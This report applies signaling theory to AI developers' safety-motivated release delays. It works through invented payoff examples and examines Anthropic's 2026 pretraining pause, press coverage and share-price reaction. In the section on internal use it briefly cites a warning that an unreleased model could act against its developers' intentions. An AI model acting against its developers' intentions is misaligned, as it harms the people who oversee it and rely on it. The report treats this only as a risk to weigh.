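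It also eliminates the equilibrium in which everyone launches on time and gets $180 million. A 5-week delay would leave an imitator with at most $100 million and a committed developer with as much as $300 million, so only a committed developer could gain from it. With more than two types, the usual choice is D1, a stronger test from the same paper. *Credible Deviations from Signaling Equilibria* (Eső and Schummer, 2008) gives a related reason why only the cheapest separating outcome survives in standard signaling games.

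The criterion can select an odd outcome when imitators are rare. If 95 percent of developers were committed, each would get $570 million by launching on time. The criterion still rejects that outcome, because a delay of about three days would be worthwhile only for a committed developer. Repeating this reasoning leads to committed developers waiting six weeks and netting $240 million each to distinguish themselves from the other 5 percent. With these costs, they benefit from being able to signal through delay only if they make up less than 40 percent of developers. *Imperfect Signaling and the Local Credibility Test* (Cai, Riley and Ye, 2006) proposes an alternative test designed to avoid selecting separation where it makes no sense.

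In practice, outsiders rarely know exactly how long a delay lasted. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list an approach in which observers see signals with some noise, so that no action comes as a complete surprise. Suppose outsiders may misjudge a delay by 2 weeks in either direction. To be sure that a developer waited 6 weeks, they would have to see a delay of 8. A committed developer would then have to wait 10 weeks to be sure that they saw 8, and at 10 weeks it has nothing left to gain. Publishing a launch date in advance would therefore save a committed developer money.

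Research on military deterrence suggests another way to reduce the sacrifice a signal requires. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies states that want to show they would fight if attacked. Ordinarily, the signal must require enough sacrifice to discourage imitation. But if a state binds itself to a signaling rule before it learns how willing it will be to fight, the actions for different levels of willingness only have to look different, so it can use the visible action that requires the least sacrifice. Most developers can't use this method, because they already know their priorities when they decide whether to delay. A new company that writes its rules before it faces commercial pressure is closer to the case in the model.

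### When a week costs both types the same

A delay prevents no harm if testing is complete and the developer waits only so that others will see it waiting. In that case, v is zero and each week costs both types $100 million. Economists call this money burning. An imitator would copy any delay shorter than 6 weeks, and a committed developer would not wait longer than 6 weeks, so no range of delays would separate the two types.

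Money burning can still separate committed developers from imitators if being believed is worth more to the committed ones. Suppose it is worth $900 million to a committed developer and $600 million to an imitator, and each week of delay costs either one $100 million. The imitator would lose money by delaying more than 6 weeks and the committed developer by delaying more than 9, so a delay between 6 and 9 weeks distinguishes them.

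This idea became well known as an explanation for advertisements that contain no information, such as a celebrity holding a soft drink. Bagwell and Ramey trace it to Nelson (1970, 1974) and Milgrom and Roberts (1986). It applies to products whose quality buyers discover only by using them. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008) summarize Milgrom and Roberts' model in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice When Price and Advertising Signal Product Quality*. In that model, high-quality producers get more repeat sales, so the first sales from advertising are worth more to them in the long run. A low-quality producer could buy the same advertisement, but fewer of its customers would come back.

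To apply this to AI, suppose any developer that customers believe is committed to safety gets $600 million in first-year contracts. During that year, customers learn whether the developer is in fact committed, and only a committed one gets another $300 million in renewals. That would produce the figures of $900 million for a committed developer and $600 million for others.

After a year of use, customers will know whether a model is reliable and follows instructions, but they may learn very little about how the developer weighs harm to strangers, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with the model. An imitator that builds reliable products for selfish reasons would also keep its customers. A delay that pays off through repeat purchases is therefore better evidence of a good product than of concern for others.

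Being believed by regulators may even be worth more to an imitator than to a committed developer, because an imitator that escapes inspection can skip expensive precautions that a committed developer would mostly take anyway. Suppose it is worth $900 million to the imitator and $600 million to the committed developer. Money burning then fails, since the imitator would outlast the committed developer by three weeks. If the delay does prevent harm, and v is again $40 million, the imitator gives up at 9 weeks and the committed developer at 10, so only a delay within that one-week range can separate them.

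Reputation also affects how long the delay must be. Spence limits the analysis to people who enter the job market so rarely that they have no reason to build a reputation for honest signals. The few leading AI developers, however, launch models every few months under the same names. An imitator that fakes commitment this year risks exposure next year. That risk lowers its expected gain from being believed, so a shorter delay is enough to deter it. This holds only if outsiders eventually find out whether the commitment was real.

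### Adding words to burned money

Developers usually explain their delays, so outsiders can interpret both the delay and the statement. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) added money burning to Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk. In the earlier example, where developers wanted outsiders to overestimate their weight on safety by 0.1, developers could convey only "low" or "high" through words alone.

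If developers can also burn money, there is an equilibrium in which outsiders learn every developer's exact weight. Under a formula in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005), each developer burns 0.2 times its weight. This amount is measured in the same units as the developer's dissatisfaction with what outsiders believe, which is the square of the gap between the belief it wants them to hold and the belief they do hold. A developer with a weight of 0.5 burns 0.10 and would like outsiders to believe its weight is 0.6. It could convince them of this by burning 0.12, but the extra 0.02 would reduce its dissatisfaction by only 0.01.

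This works even though a unit of burned money costs every developer the same, because developers want outsiders to believe different things. A developer with a weight of 0.2 doesn't want outsiders to believe its weight is 0.9, so it won't burn money to convince them. Outsiders benefit from the extra precision of full revelation, but developers are worse off. Counting both burned money and dissatisfaction, the average developer loses 0.11 under full revelation, compared with about 0.04 when developers use only the words "low" and "high."

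Kartik (2005), in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks' main theorem. They claimed that burned money could always reveal the types at the top of the scale exactly without reducing the number of messages the other types could use, but their proof left out part of a derivative. Kartik shows that exact revelation is still possible but may leave the other types with one fewer message.

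Another of Kartik's results is more useful for judging statements about a delay. Except in borderline cases, burning money can't make talk credible if it wouldn't be credible by itself. Suppose two developers burn the same amount, and one talks about its duty to humanity while the other mentions routine testing. If both would exaggerate too much to be believed on words alone, outsiders should ignore the statements and look only at what each developer gave up.

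Small sacrifices also reveal little more than talk does. Kartik proves that as the most a developer can sacrifice shrinks toward zero, every equilibrium approaches one in which developers only talk. In the example above, a cap of 0.02 on the sacrifice would let developers reveal exact weights only up to 0.1. A delay of a few days should therefore change outsiders' beliefs about as much as a press release does.

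A cap can also make the developers with the highest weights hard to tell apart. In the longer paper, Kartik finds that D1 eliminates few equilibria once talk and money are combined, so he applies a stricter test, which he warns is quite strong for this model. In the equilibria that survive it, developers with low weights can reveal themselves by burning different amounts, but all those above some weight burn the maximum and can distinguish themselves only by what they say. If competition prevented anyone from delaying more than two months, for example, a two-month delay might not distinguish a fairly committed developer from a very committed one.

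### Imitators that can wait more cheaply

The calculations so far used the same weekly loss of profit for both types of developer. But that loss depends heavily on a developer's position in the market, and this is the most serious problem with using delays as signals.

Suppose an imitator's new model would bring in $100 million a week, but half of that would come from customers who would otherwise keep paying for its older model. Each week of delay then costs the imitator $50 million. If being seen as committed is worth $600 million, it would copy any delay shorter than 600/50, or 12 weeks. Suppose a committed developer loses the full $100 million a week but values the harm avoided at $40 million a week. Its net loss is $60 million a week, so it will wait at most 600/60, or 10 weeks. The imitator would therefore copy any delay the committed developer is willing to accept.

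A delay can separate the two developers only if each week costs the imitator at least as much as the committed developer's net weekly cost, which is $60 million here. If the imitator loses less than that, its market position more than offsets its lack of concern for safety.

Outsiders usually don't know which imitators lose less by waiting. Suppose that of 100 developers, 30 are committed, 35 are imitators that lose $100 million for each week of delay, and 35 are imitators that lose $50 million. If the committed developers and the imitators that lose $50 million delay, and the others launch on time, a developer that delays has a 30/65 chance of being committed, or about 46 percent. Outsiders then reward it with 46 percent of $600 million, or about $277 million.

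A 4-week delay costs a committed developer a net $240 million and the second group of imitators $200 million, so both wait. It would cost the first group of imitators $400 million, so they launch on time. Observing a delay therefore raises the probability that a developer is committed from 30 to only 46 percent, compared with 100 percent in the simple model.

The problem is smaller if outsiders can see a developer's market position. Suppose everyone knows a developer loses only $50 million for each week it delays. If it is an imitator, it will give up at 12 weeks. If it is committed, it could wait up to 60 weeks, because each week has a net cost of only $10 million. In practice, a committed developer would stop much sooner, since testing probably finds the worst faults first. Outsiders could therefore require a 12-week delay from this developer and a 6-week delay from one that loses $100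 million a week.

Spence shows that such double standards can also arise for no good reason. In one example, men and women have the same abilities and costs of education, but employers require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Both requirements lie within the range that separates able workers from others, so employers' experience confirms both. Outsiders could likewise require a 6-week delay from a developer with a cautious image and a 9-week delay from a developer without one, and never see evidence that the difference was arbitrary.

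### Why higher stakes make delays less informative

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies signaling by people who differ in two ways. Their natural action is what they would do if they were not trying to send a signal, and their gaming ability is how easily they can go beyond it. For a developer, the natural action is the delay it would choose if nobody were watching. That delay is zero in the simple model, but a committed developer might wait a few weeks anyway while it runs the most valuable tests.

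Suppose one hypothetical developer would delay a release by 6 weeks if no one were watching, and adds 1 week for every $200 million that a reputation for caution is worth. A second would delay by only 1 week if no one were watching, but waiting costs it little, so it adds 3 weeks for every $200 million.

| Value of a reputation for caution | First developer's delay | Second developer's delay |
|---|---|---|
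| 0 | 6 weeks | 1 week |
| $200 million | 7 weeks | 4 weeks |
| $400 million | 8 weeks | 7 weeks |
| $600 million | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |

When being believed is worth $600 million, the developer that cares less about safety delays longer. Frankel and Kartik show more generally that as the incentive to signal grows, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action. In Spence's model, by contrast, the types still separate when the value of being believed doubles to $1.2 billion, but this takes a longer and more expensive delay of between 12 and 20 weeks.

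In a linear version of the model, observed delays quickly become less informative as the incentive strengthens. Suppose natural delays and gaming ability vary equally across developers and are unrelated. At an incentive strength of 1, differences in natural delay account for half of the variation in observed delays. Their share falls to a fifth at a strength of 2 and a tenth at 3.

Frankel and Kartik also find that showing an action to additional observers can leave the existing ones worse informed. If only regulators reward delays, they may learn a good deal from a delay. Once customers and recruits reward delays too, developers have more reason to delay for show, and regulators learn less.

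A regulator can respond by promising to give delays less weight than the evidence justifies. In an example from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), a decision-maker first takes the data at face value, raising its estimate by 1 for each unit observed. People respond by manipulating the data, and the decision-maker lowers its response until it matches what the data justify, at 0.7. It would do better to commit to 0.6. People would then manipulate the data less, and the data would justify a response of about 0.75, but the decision-maker has to stay at 0.6 because raising its response would bring the manipulation back.

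According to Frankel and Kartik (2020), in slides on *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, the best reduction never exceeds about 21 percent in the linear model if the two traits are unrelated. Frankel and Kartik add that the response should be stronger if the manipulation is itself useful. This matters for a regulator because even an imitator's delay can prevent harm if the developer spends the time fixing faults.

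Customers would find it harder to make such a promise. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank loses ground to competitors if it deliberately underuses credit data, and a customer choosing between AI suppliers is in a similar position.

### Leaders, laggards and cash-rich companies

A delay may cost a market leader relatively little, even though it has the most sales to lose. If its existing model is already the best on the market, many customers will keep using it, as they could with GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. A delay can cost a leader more when its advantage is narrow, because a few weeks may be enough for a rival to overtake it and win customers who don't return.

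Laggards differ just as much in what they lose by delaying a release. A company whose new model is weaker than its rivals' loses little by holding it back, as Google may have found with Gemini 3.5 Pro, so it could easily cite safety as the reason. A laggard whose new model would put it in first place might lose more from a month's delay than any other developer.

An observer needs to consider what customers would do during the delay. The developer loses little from customers who keep paying for its older model, and some weeks of revenue from those who wait. It can lose years of revenue from customers who sign long contracts with a rival, so a committed developer that expects many to do so may launch on time despite its concern about harm.

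Cash reserves affect how long a company can afford to delay, even when its rival would lose the same revenue. Suppose a committed start-up has to borrow to cover its losses, so that each dollar lost now hurts it as much as $1.50 would hurt a rich company, while the rewards of being believed arrive later, when money is no longer short. A week of delay then costs the start-up the equivalent of $150 million, or $110 million after subtracting the $40 million value it places on avoiding harm. It will wait at most 600/110, or about 5.5 weeks. A cash-rich imitator that loses $100 million a week will copy any delay shorter than 6 weeks, so the start-up can't distinguish itself by waiting.

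A regulator could reduce this confusion by asking for sales forecasts, customer contracts and cash balances from before the delay, and using them to estimate what each week cost the developer. Most customers and recruits can't get those documents. They can at least avoid ranking developers by the length of their delays, and check whether an older model was still selling well and whether a rival launched during the delay.

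## Subtracting what the developer gains by delaying

So far, this report has assumed the weekly cost of a delay. To estimate it, an observer has to compare the profit the developer would make by launching on schedule with what it would make by waiting. Anything that is the same either way, such as money already spent on training, doesn't count. Waiting also brings gains, and a delay that looks expensive may cost little once the observer subtracts them.

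### Losses and gains to count

Besides losing the sales and customers already described, a developer that delays a release has less time in which it can charge extra for having the best model.

Some of the gains from delaying don't depend on anyone thinking the developer is committed to safety. Chips that would have served the new model's customers can do other work. If the developer fixes a fault before launch, nobody can sue over the harm it would have done. A model described as too powerful to sell also attracts publicity. Other gains, mainly recruits and goodwill with regulators, come only if outsiders believe the developer is committed. In the separation condition, the gains that depend on this belief make up the reward R, and the rest reduce the weekly cost k.

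Here is an invented six-week delay, chosen so that the losses match the earlier figure of $100 million a week.

| Effect of waiting six weeks | $ million |
|---|---|
| Missed sales, after subtracting sales of older models | −300 |
| Customers lost for good | −150 |
| Shorter lead | −150 |
| Computing power freed for other work | +80 |
| Avoided liability | +60 |
| Internal use that rivals can't match | +40 |
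| Publicity for the model's power | +60 |
| Total, before any reward for seeming committed | −360 |

The liability figure assumes that six weeks of repairs cut the chance of a $2 billion judgment from 5 to 2 percent. The developer gains more from repairs when its own tests have found a fault, since a victim's lawyers could use the results to show that the company knew. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants new AI laws to keep this pressure from liability in place. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that companies should be held responsible for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care.

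The delay in the table costs $60 million a week instead of $100 million. If being believed is still worth $600 million, an imitator will copy any delay shorter than 600/60, or 10 weeks. A committed developer that would give up $40 million a week to prevent harm to others, beyond any damages it would have to pay, loses a net $20 million a week and will wait up to 30 weeks. The delays that separate the two therefore run from 10 to 30 weeks instead of 6 to 10. An observer who counted only the losses would trust a developer after six weeks, but an imitator could wait that long and still come out $240 million ahead.

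An observer should count the gains and losses the developer could expect when it decided to delay, because a delay that turned out to be profitable may have looked like a sacrifice at the time.

### The charge that delays are publicity

*Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) responds to Amodei's September call for a slowdown by describing Anthropic's warnings of existential risk as marketing. Trent wrote that talk of slowing the frontier "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat," and found the timing suspicious because Anthropic had published a report on criminals' misuse of its Claude models only days earlier. Amodei had already acknowledged in the September essay that the company's warnings get it accused of hype and of seeking rules that favor it.

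Readers can take the charge into account without settling Amodei's motives. If announcing a delay attracts customers, it does so for an imitator too, so both types of developer lose less by delaying. A developer can also use the same delay more than once. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei defended Anthropic's record in October 2026 by pointing out that it had held back its Mythos model for four months.

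A delay can publicize a model, but the developer can't sell that model until the delay ends, and some customers and legislators will conclude that its products are dangerous. The publicity is probably worth most when the model exists and the developer can describe what it does. It is worth less when the developer only postpones building a model, and nothing when nobody hears of the delay. Comparing sales of the developer's older models before and after the announcement would give a rough measure of the publicity's value.

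### Internal use of models that nobody can buy

A developer that withholds a model from customers can still let its own staff use it to write code and run experiments. The staff would also use the model after a launch, so only part of this benefit comes from the delay. During a delay, rivals can't buy access to the model for their own research or train their models on its answers. The developer can also run more copies internally, on chips that would otherwise serve customers.

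Internal use also limits how much harm a delay prevents. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that before any customer sees a model, people inside the company could misuse it, or it could act against its developers' intentions. METR, which tests advanced models, wants developers to publish their policies for these risks and protect whistleblowers better. *Beware delaying public deployment* adds that a large gap between public and internal models makes it harder for society to understand the technology and respond in time.

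Suppose internal use continues without restrictions, so the delay in the table prevents only a quarter as much harm. A committed developer would then give up $10 million a week for the delay instead of $40 million. Its net cost rises to $50 million a week, and it will wait at most 12 weeks. An imitator will still wait up to 10 weeks, so the range of delays that separates the two shrinks from 20 weeks to 2. An outsider therefore needs to ask who inside the company is using a withheld model, and for what.

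### What Anthropic announced on November 30

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described steps that Anthropic was already taking voluntarily. Four of these steps slowed its work.

Anthropic delayed pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January," according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January.

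Anthropic had also "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)," as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The pause was to last until the company improved its misuse classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Another frontier model was ready for staff, but Anthropic limited its internal use while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

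According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that build and run its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens in the preceding months.

Several reports conflated these steps. Johnson wrote that Anthropic was delaying its latest model's public release by six weeks, but Amodei applied the six-week figure only to pretraining. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with the pause in launches, which is in the essay but has no stated length. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described the pretraining decision correctly. The distinction matters because the company gives up different things with each step.

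| Step | What Anthropic gives up | What offsets the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Later pretraining | Early sales of the next generation, and part of its lead | Chips for other work; existing models still sell |
| Postponed launches | Sales now, for an unknown period | Recent models still sell; lower risk of liability |
| Restricted internal use | Some speed in research and coding | Lower risk of an accident; no sales lost |
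| Staff moved to safety work | Faster progress on new models | Better-protected weights and more reliable products |

Only the postponed launches are, strictly speaking, release delays, and their cost is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, so customers had new models to use. Amodei said the pause was recent, but that doesn't establish whether it came before or after those launches, and the reports don't identify the models it held back. An observer who can't tell how late a launch was, or what the model would have earned, shouldn't assign the pause a large cost merely because Amodei called it costly.

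The loss from later pretraining depends on how much time Anthropic can recover. According to Rojas, Amodei says in a footnote that smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up "some (but far from all) of the delay." If that means less than half, a six-week delay in training would still set Anthropic back three to six weeks. At $100 million a week, the next generation's sales would fall by $300 million to $600 million, before subtracting what Anthropic earned with the chips in the meantime.

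Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to want a reputation for caution that month. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety had declared that it was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company. Johnson adds that voters' anger at AI had helped define the midterm elections, and that the leader of the new Democratic House majority had promised to make regulating AI a top priority. An imitator in that position would have had more to gain from a delay than a year earlier.

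### If investors reward the delay

Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened that Monday. If the delay caused the rise, delaying may be poor evidence that the company puts safety ahead of profit.

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn after its costs. If a delay by itself raises the price, investors must think the delay will bring in more than it costs. For a company worth $1 trillion, a 7 percent rise is $70 billion, nearly 200 times the $360 million net cost in the example above. If an imitator could count on even a small fraction of that, it would announce a delay too, and outsiders would learn nothing from a delay.

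A rise would remove the cost that was supposed to make the delay informative, but only if the delay caused the rise and Anthropic could have predicted it. It wouldn't show that Anthropic is an imitator, since a committed developer also welcomes a decision that turns out to be profitable.

### What else moved the shares

Economists use an event study to isolate the effect of an announcement on a share price. They estimate how the shares would have moved that day without it, and subtract:

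abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the shares usually move with the market, and α is their average daily drift. Economists estimate both from earlier trading, preferably over many months. They then compare the abnormal return with the shares' ordinary daily swings, because a 7 percent move is much more unusual for a steady company than for a volatile one.

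Anthropic listed on November 19, according to the Associated Press, so its shares had traded for only six days before the announcement. That is far too short a period to estimate β or the size of an ordinary swing in the share price, and newly listed shares are often volatile.

The overall market explains little of the rise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) puts the Nasdaq's gain that Monday at 1.45 percent. Even if Anthropic's shares usually moved twice as much as the Nasdaq, the market would account for only 2.9 percentage points of their gain at the close, leaving about 13. But the shares had risen 10.98 percent the Friday before, without the essay. The 7 percent rise at the opening is unremarkable by comparison.

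A competing explanation was the rumors, spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had used AI to find a way to defeat widely used encryption. The company hadn't confirmed them, and Nolan reports that some experts thought the claims were exaggerated. At 6:13 a.m. Eastern time on Monday, *Anthropic-Aktie im Aufwind* (2026), a German article for investors, already described the shares as rising and linked the rise to a cryptic post by one of Anthropic's security engineers. Lotz's report on the essay came almost three hours later.

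Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Spiking as Rumors Fly That It's Discovered Something Earth-Shaking*, attributes most of the rise in Anthropic's share price to news about encryption and doesn't mention the delay. The shares had fallen from their $83 offering price into the $70s the week before, during a wider sell-off, but reached $107 on Monday, up 36 percent in five days. Reuters had reported that day that Anthropic was planning an announcement about post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Part of the gain may have been a recovery from the sell-off.

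A much shorter window could separate these influences. Lotz's report appeared at 9:07 a.m., 23 minutes before regular trading began, so traders may have had time to react before the opening. Comparing trades in the minutes just before and after the essay appeared would exclude most of the effect of the weekend's rumors. The comparison would still measure the effect of the whole essay, which also called for laws that would slow Anthropic's rivals. Investors might have liked the prospect of those laws and disliked the delay.

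The evidence so far doesn't show that the delay raised the share price. It does suggest the delay didn't cause a large fall, because a delay that investors considered ruinous would probably have outweighed the effect of a rumor. This is weak evidence that the delay's cost was modest.

### Could Anthropic have expected a reward?

An imitator has to decide whether to delay before it sees how the market reacts. In November, managers had little reason to count on a 7 percent gain. Google's shares had fallen on news that its Gemini model was late, though weak performance caused that delay. Jackson had also seen signs in September that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. If an imitator thought a 7 percent rise and a 7 percent fall were equally likely, its expected gain from the market was zero.

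Knowing when Anthropic made the decision would help clarify its motive. If it decided before the listing, it wasn't trying to raise the price of shares that had fallen below their offering price. That motive is possible if it decided in the last week of November, but insiders usually agree not to sell for several months after a listing, so a one-day jump would have been worth little to them personally. The $81 billion also made a delay easier to afford, whatever happened to the shares afterwards.

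The company's value may also have risen because investors thought the delay made a disaster less likely. Suppose that a theft of the weights or a serious accident would destroy half of a company's value, and that a delay cuts the chance of this from 4 to 3 percent. The company is then worth 0.5 percent more, or $5 billion if its value is $1 trillion. That far exceeds the $360 million cost in the example, so even an imitator would choose to wait. But to explain the whole rise, the delay would have to cut the chance of disaster by 14 percentage points, which is implausible for six weeks of security work.

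The delay may also have reassured investors about Anthropic's position in the market, because a company that can give up six weeks presumably has a comfortable lead. An imitator with a strong lead could reassure them in the same way, but one that was secretly falling behind would have trouble keeping their confidence once its next results came out. Investor confidence of this kind therefore depends on a developer's lead and is little evidence of its concern for safety.

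Whatever caused the rise, other developers have now read in a headline that a safety delay lifted a company's shares. In the first worked example, a delay raised an observer's estimate from 0.30 to 0.56. If the headline increases imitators' probability of delaying from 0.2 to 0.5, the next delay will raise the estimate from 0.30 to only 0.34. Anthropic's decision could therefore make later delays less informative even if the company was sincere.

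### Is six weeks a lot?

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. That description is reasonable if the delay shortens the lead by the full six weeks, which is almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival and 12 to 23 percent of the lead over Chinese developers. These shares would be smaller if the developer recovered part of the time or if its rivals were also delayed. OpenAI had paused training twice that year.

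The speed of Anthropic's work also affects how much it gives up by delaying. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that a monitoring group found early in November that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as fast as it had the year before. At that speed, a six-week delay could lose as much progress as Anthropic made in 12 weeks last year. But even if all progress stopped for those six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring as much progress as 92 weeks at the old speed. Anthropic could therefore make a real sacrifice and still move much faster than it used to.

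Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that uses its model to estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is so small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues.

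Both estimates could be right because they measure different things. Anthropic might launch its next model several weeks late, losing those weeks of sales, but delay reaching a more distant level of capability by only days. The delay would then cost money but prevent little of the harm that Lifland worries about. A committed developer that agreed with Lifland's model would have had less reason to choose this sacrifice, unless it mainly wanted time to secure the weights or to set an example.

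Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic's voluntary steps, especially a 14-day wait before using new models for AI research, fall far short of what the danger requires. Häggström wants the company to stop even if its rivals don't. This argument about what a developer ought to do doesn't settle how likely an imitator would have been to take the same steps, because a delay that is much too short to make AI safe can still be longer than an imitator would accept.

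### Was there a natural gap between training runs?

The most damaging possibility is that Anthropic gave up nothing by delaying. Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and needed its chips for post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into a product. The announced delay would then be part of the normal cycle.

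Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that using such a public statement as cover for racing ahead would be egregious, and that someone inside would expose it. Afterimage thought that faking a pause would sacrifice people's trust in Anthropic for very minor gains. These are good reasons to doubt an outright lie, but a natural gap wouldn't require lying. Amodei wrote that the delay was "primarily" for security and alignment, which allows for other reasons. A company could sincerely plan to start in November, find that its data or chips weren't ready, and welcome the chance to improve security while it waited.

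RogerDearnaley pointed to the other sacrifices in the essay, particularly the transfer of researchers to safety work. The transfer is probably the best public evidence of a real sacrifice, because a gap in pretraining doesn't explain why dozens of people had already left model-building teams indefinitely. The gap does make lending out pretraining staff for a few weeks less disruptive, so it matters how many of the latest 100 return when the run begins.

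The release calendar doesn't help much. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 in November. Rojas finds the pause notable after such rapid launches, but a company that has just released several models might have paused anyway. Launch dates also don't show when pretraining ended, since post-training and testing come between pretraining and launch.

Anthropic's records could settle the matter. A schedule from before the decision would show whether November was a firm date. Chip usage records would show whether the run was ready to start and whether the chips then did work that Anthropic had already planned for those weeks. The usual interval between its earlier pretraining runs would also help. Outside evaluators now working at Anthropic might be able to see such records, but the public can't.

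To see how much it matters whether the run was ready, suppose an observer starts with a 0.30 probability that the developer is committed. The observer also thinks it equally likely that the run was ready or that there was a natural gap anyway. If the run was ready, a committed developer would postpone it with probability 0.4 and an imitator with probability 0.15. If there was a gap anyway, the developer would give up nothing by presenting it as a safety delay, and a committed developer would do so with probability 0.3 and an imitator with probability 0.4. On these guesses, the announcement raises the probability that the developer is committed only to 0.35. Proof that the run was ready would raise it to 0.53, and proof of a natural gap would lower it to 0.24, below the initial estimate.

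## What rival developers can infer from a costly delay

A rival cares less about a developer's priorities than about what the developer will do next. If the rival expects the developer to spend months on careful testing, it may be able to do the same, and if it expects the developer to rush, it will probably rush too. Knowing that a developer is committed to safety isn't enough to predict what it will do, because even a committed developer may rush when it expects everyone else to.

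Forward induction means predicting a player's next move from what the player has just given up. In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) asked which equilibria are self-enforcing and listed three conditions that seemed necessary. Players should reason backward from the end of the game and repeatedly rule out choices that are never worth making, and writing the same game down differently shouldn't change the answer.

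In one of their examples, a player can take 2 and stop, or give it up and play on. If she plays on, she and a partner each choose between two options without seeing the other's choice. If they agree on her favorite, she gets 5 and her partner gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if they agree on the partner's favorite, and both get nothing if they disagree. If she gives up a certain 2, she must be hoping for the 5, since every other result is worse for her than stopping. Her partner should therefore choose her favorite too.

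Two later papers studied players who can burn money before the game starts: *Signaling and Forward Induction in a Market Entry Context* (van Damme, 1990) and *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice* (Ben-Porath and Dekel, 1992). Both found that a player may get what she wants without burning any money, merely because she could have burned it.

### Choosing a testing standard

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, must each adopt a testing standard without seeing the other's choice. Customers will accept either standard, but only if both developers use it. If both choose standard A, Alder gets a payoff of 3 and Birch gets 1. These payoffs are reversed if both choose standard B, and neither developer gets anything if they choose different standards. Both agreements are equilibria, so we can't tell from the payoffs alone which one the developers will reach.

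Now suppose Alder can first publicly give up 1 unit of payoff, for example by delaying a finished model that needs no more testing. Birch cannot do this.

1. If Alder burns 1 and then chooses B, it gets at most 1 − 1 = 0. Without burning anything, it could choose A a quarter of the time at random and B otherwise, which pays 0.75 on average whatever Birch does. Alder will therefore never burn 1 and then choose B.
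2. Birch can work this out. If it sees Alder burn 1, it expects Alder to choose A, and it chooses A as well, because 1 is better than nothing.
3. Alder can therefore get 3 − 1 = 2 by burning. Choosing B without burning pays at most 1, so Alder won't do that either.
4. Birch can work this out too. Even if Alder burns nothing, Birch expects A and chooses A.
5. Alder now gets 3 if it doesn't burn and 2 if it does, so it doesn't burn.

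Alder gets its favorite standard without delaying anything. Ben-Porath and Dekel prove a general version of this result for two-player games with finitely many choices. It applies when one player has a single favorite outcome, the other player would do worse by not going along with it, and the first player can burn money in small enough steps. Van Damme reaches the same result for a market with room for only one firm. If only one of two firms can advertise before they decide whether to enter, that firm enters without ever buying an advertisement, and its competitor stays out.

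If real developers reasoned this way, rivals would give in to any developer that could sustain a long delay, and nobody would ever observe the delay. But this requires Birch to follow the argument through step 4 and Alder to trust that Birch will. Step 2 is much less demanding for both, so an actual delay should be easier to understand than a merely possible one.

### Racing or taking care

Although the developers disagree about the best standard, in a race they may agree about the best outcome and still fail to reach it. Suppose that Alder and Birch each choose between testing carefully and rushing. If both take care, each gets a payoff of 4, and if both rush, each gets 2. If only one rushes, it gets 3 and its careful rival gets 0. Mutual care and mutual rushing are both equilibria. If p is the probability that Alder takes care, Birch gets 4p on average by taking care and 3p + 2(1 − p) by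 rushing, so taking care is better for Birch only if p is more than two-thirds.

Alder can try to reassure Birch with a visible sacrifice of 1.5.

| Alder's plan | Alder's payoff if Birch takes care | Alder's payoff if Birch rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Rush without a sacrifice | 3 | 2 |
| Take care without a sacrifice | 4 | 0 |
| Sacrifice 1.5, then rush | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Sacrifice 1.5, then take care | 2.5 | −1.5 |

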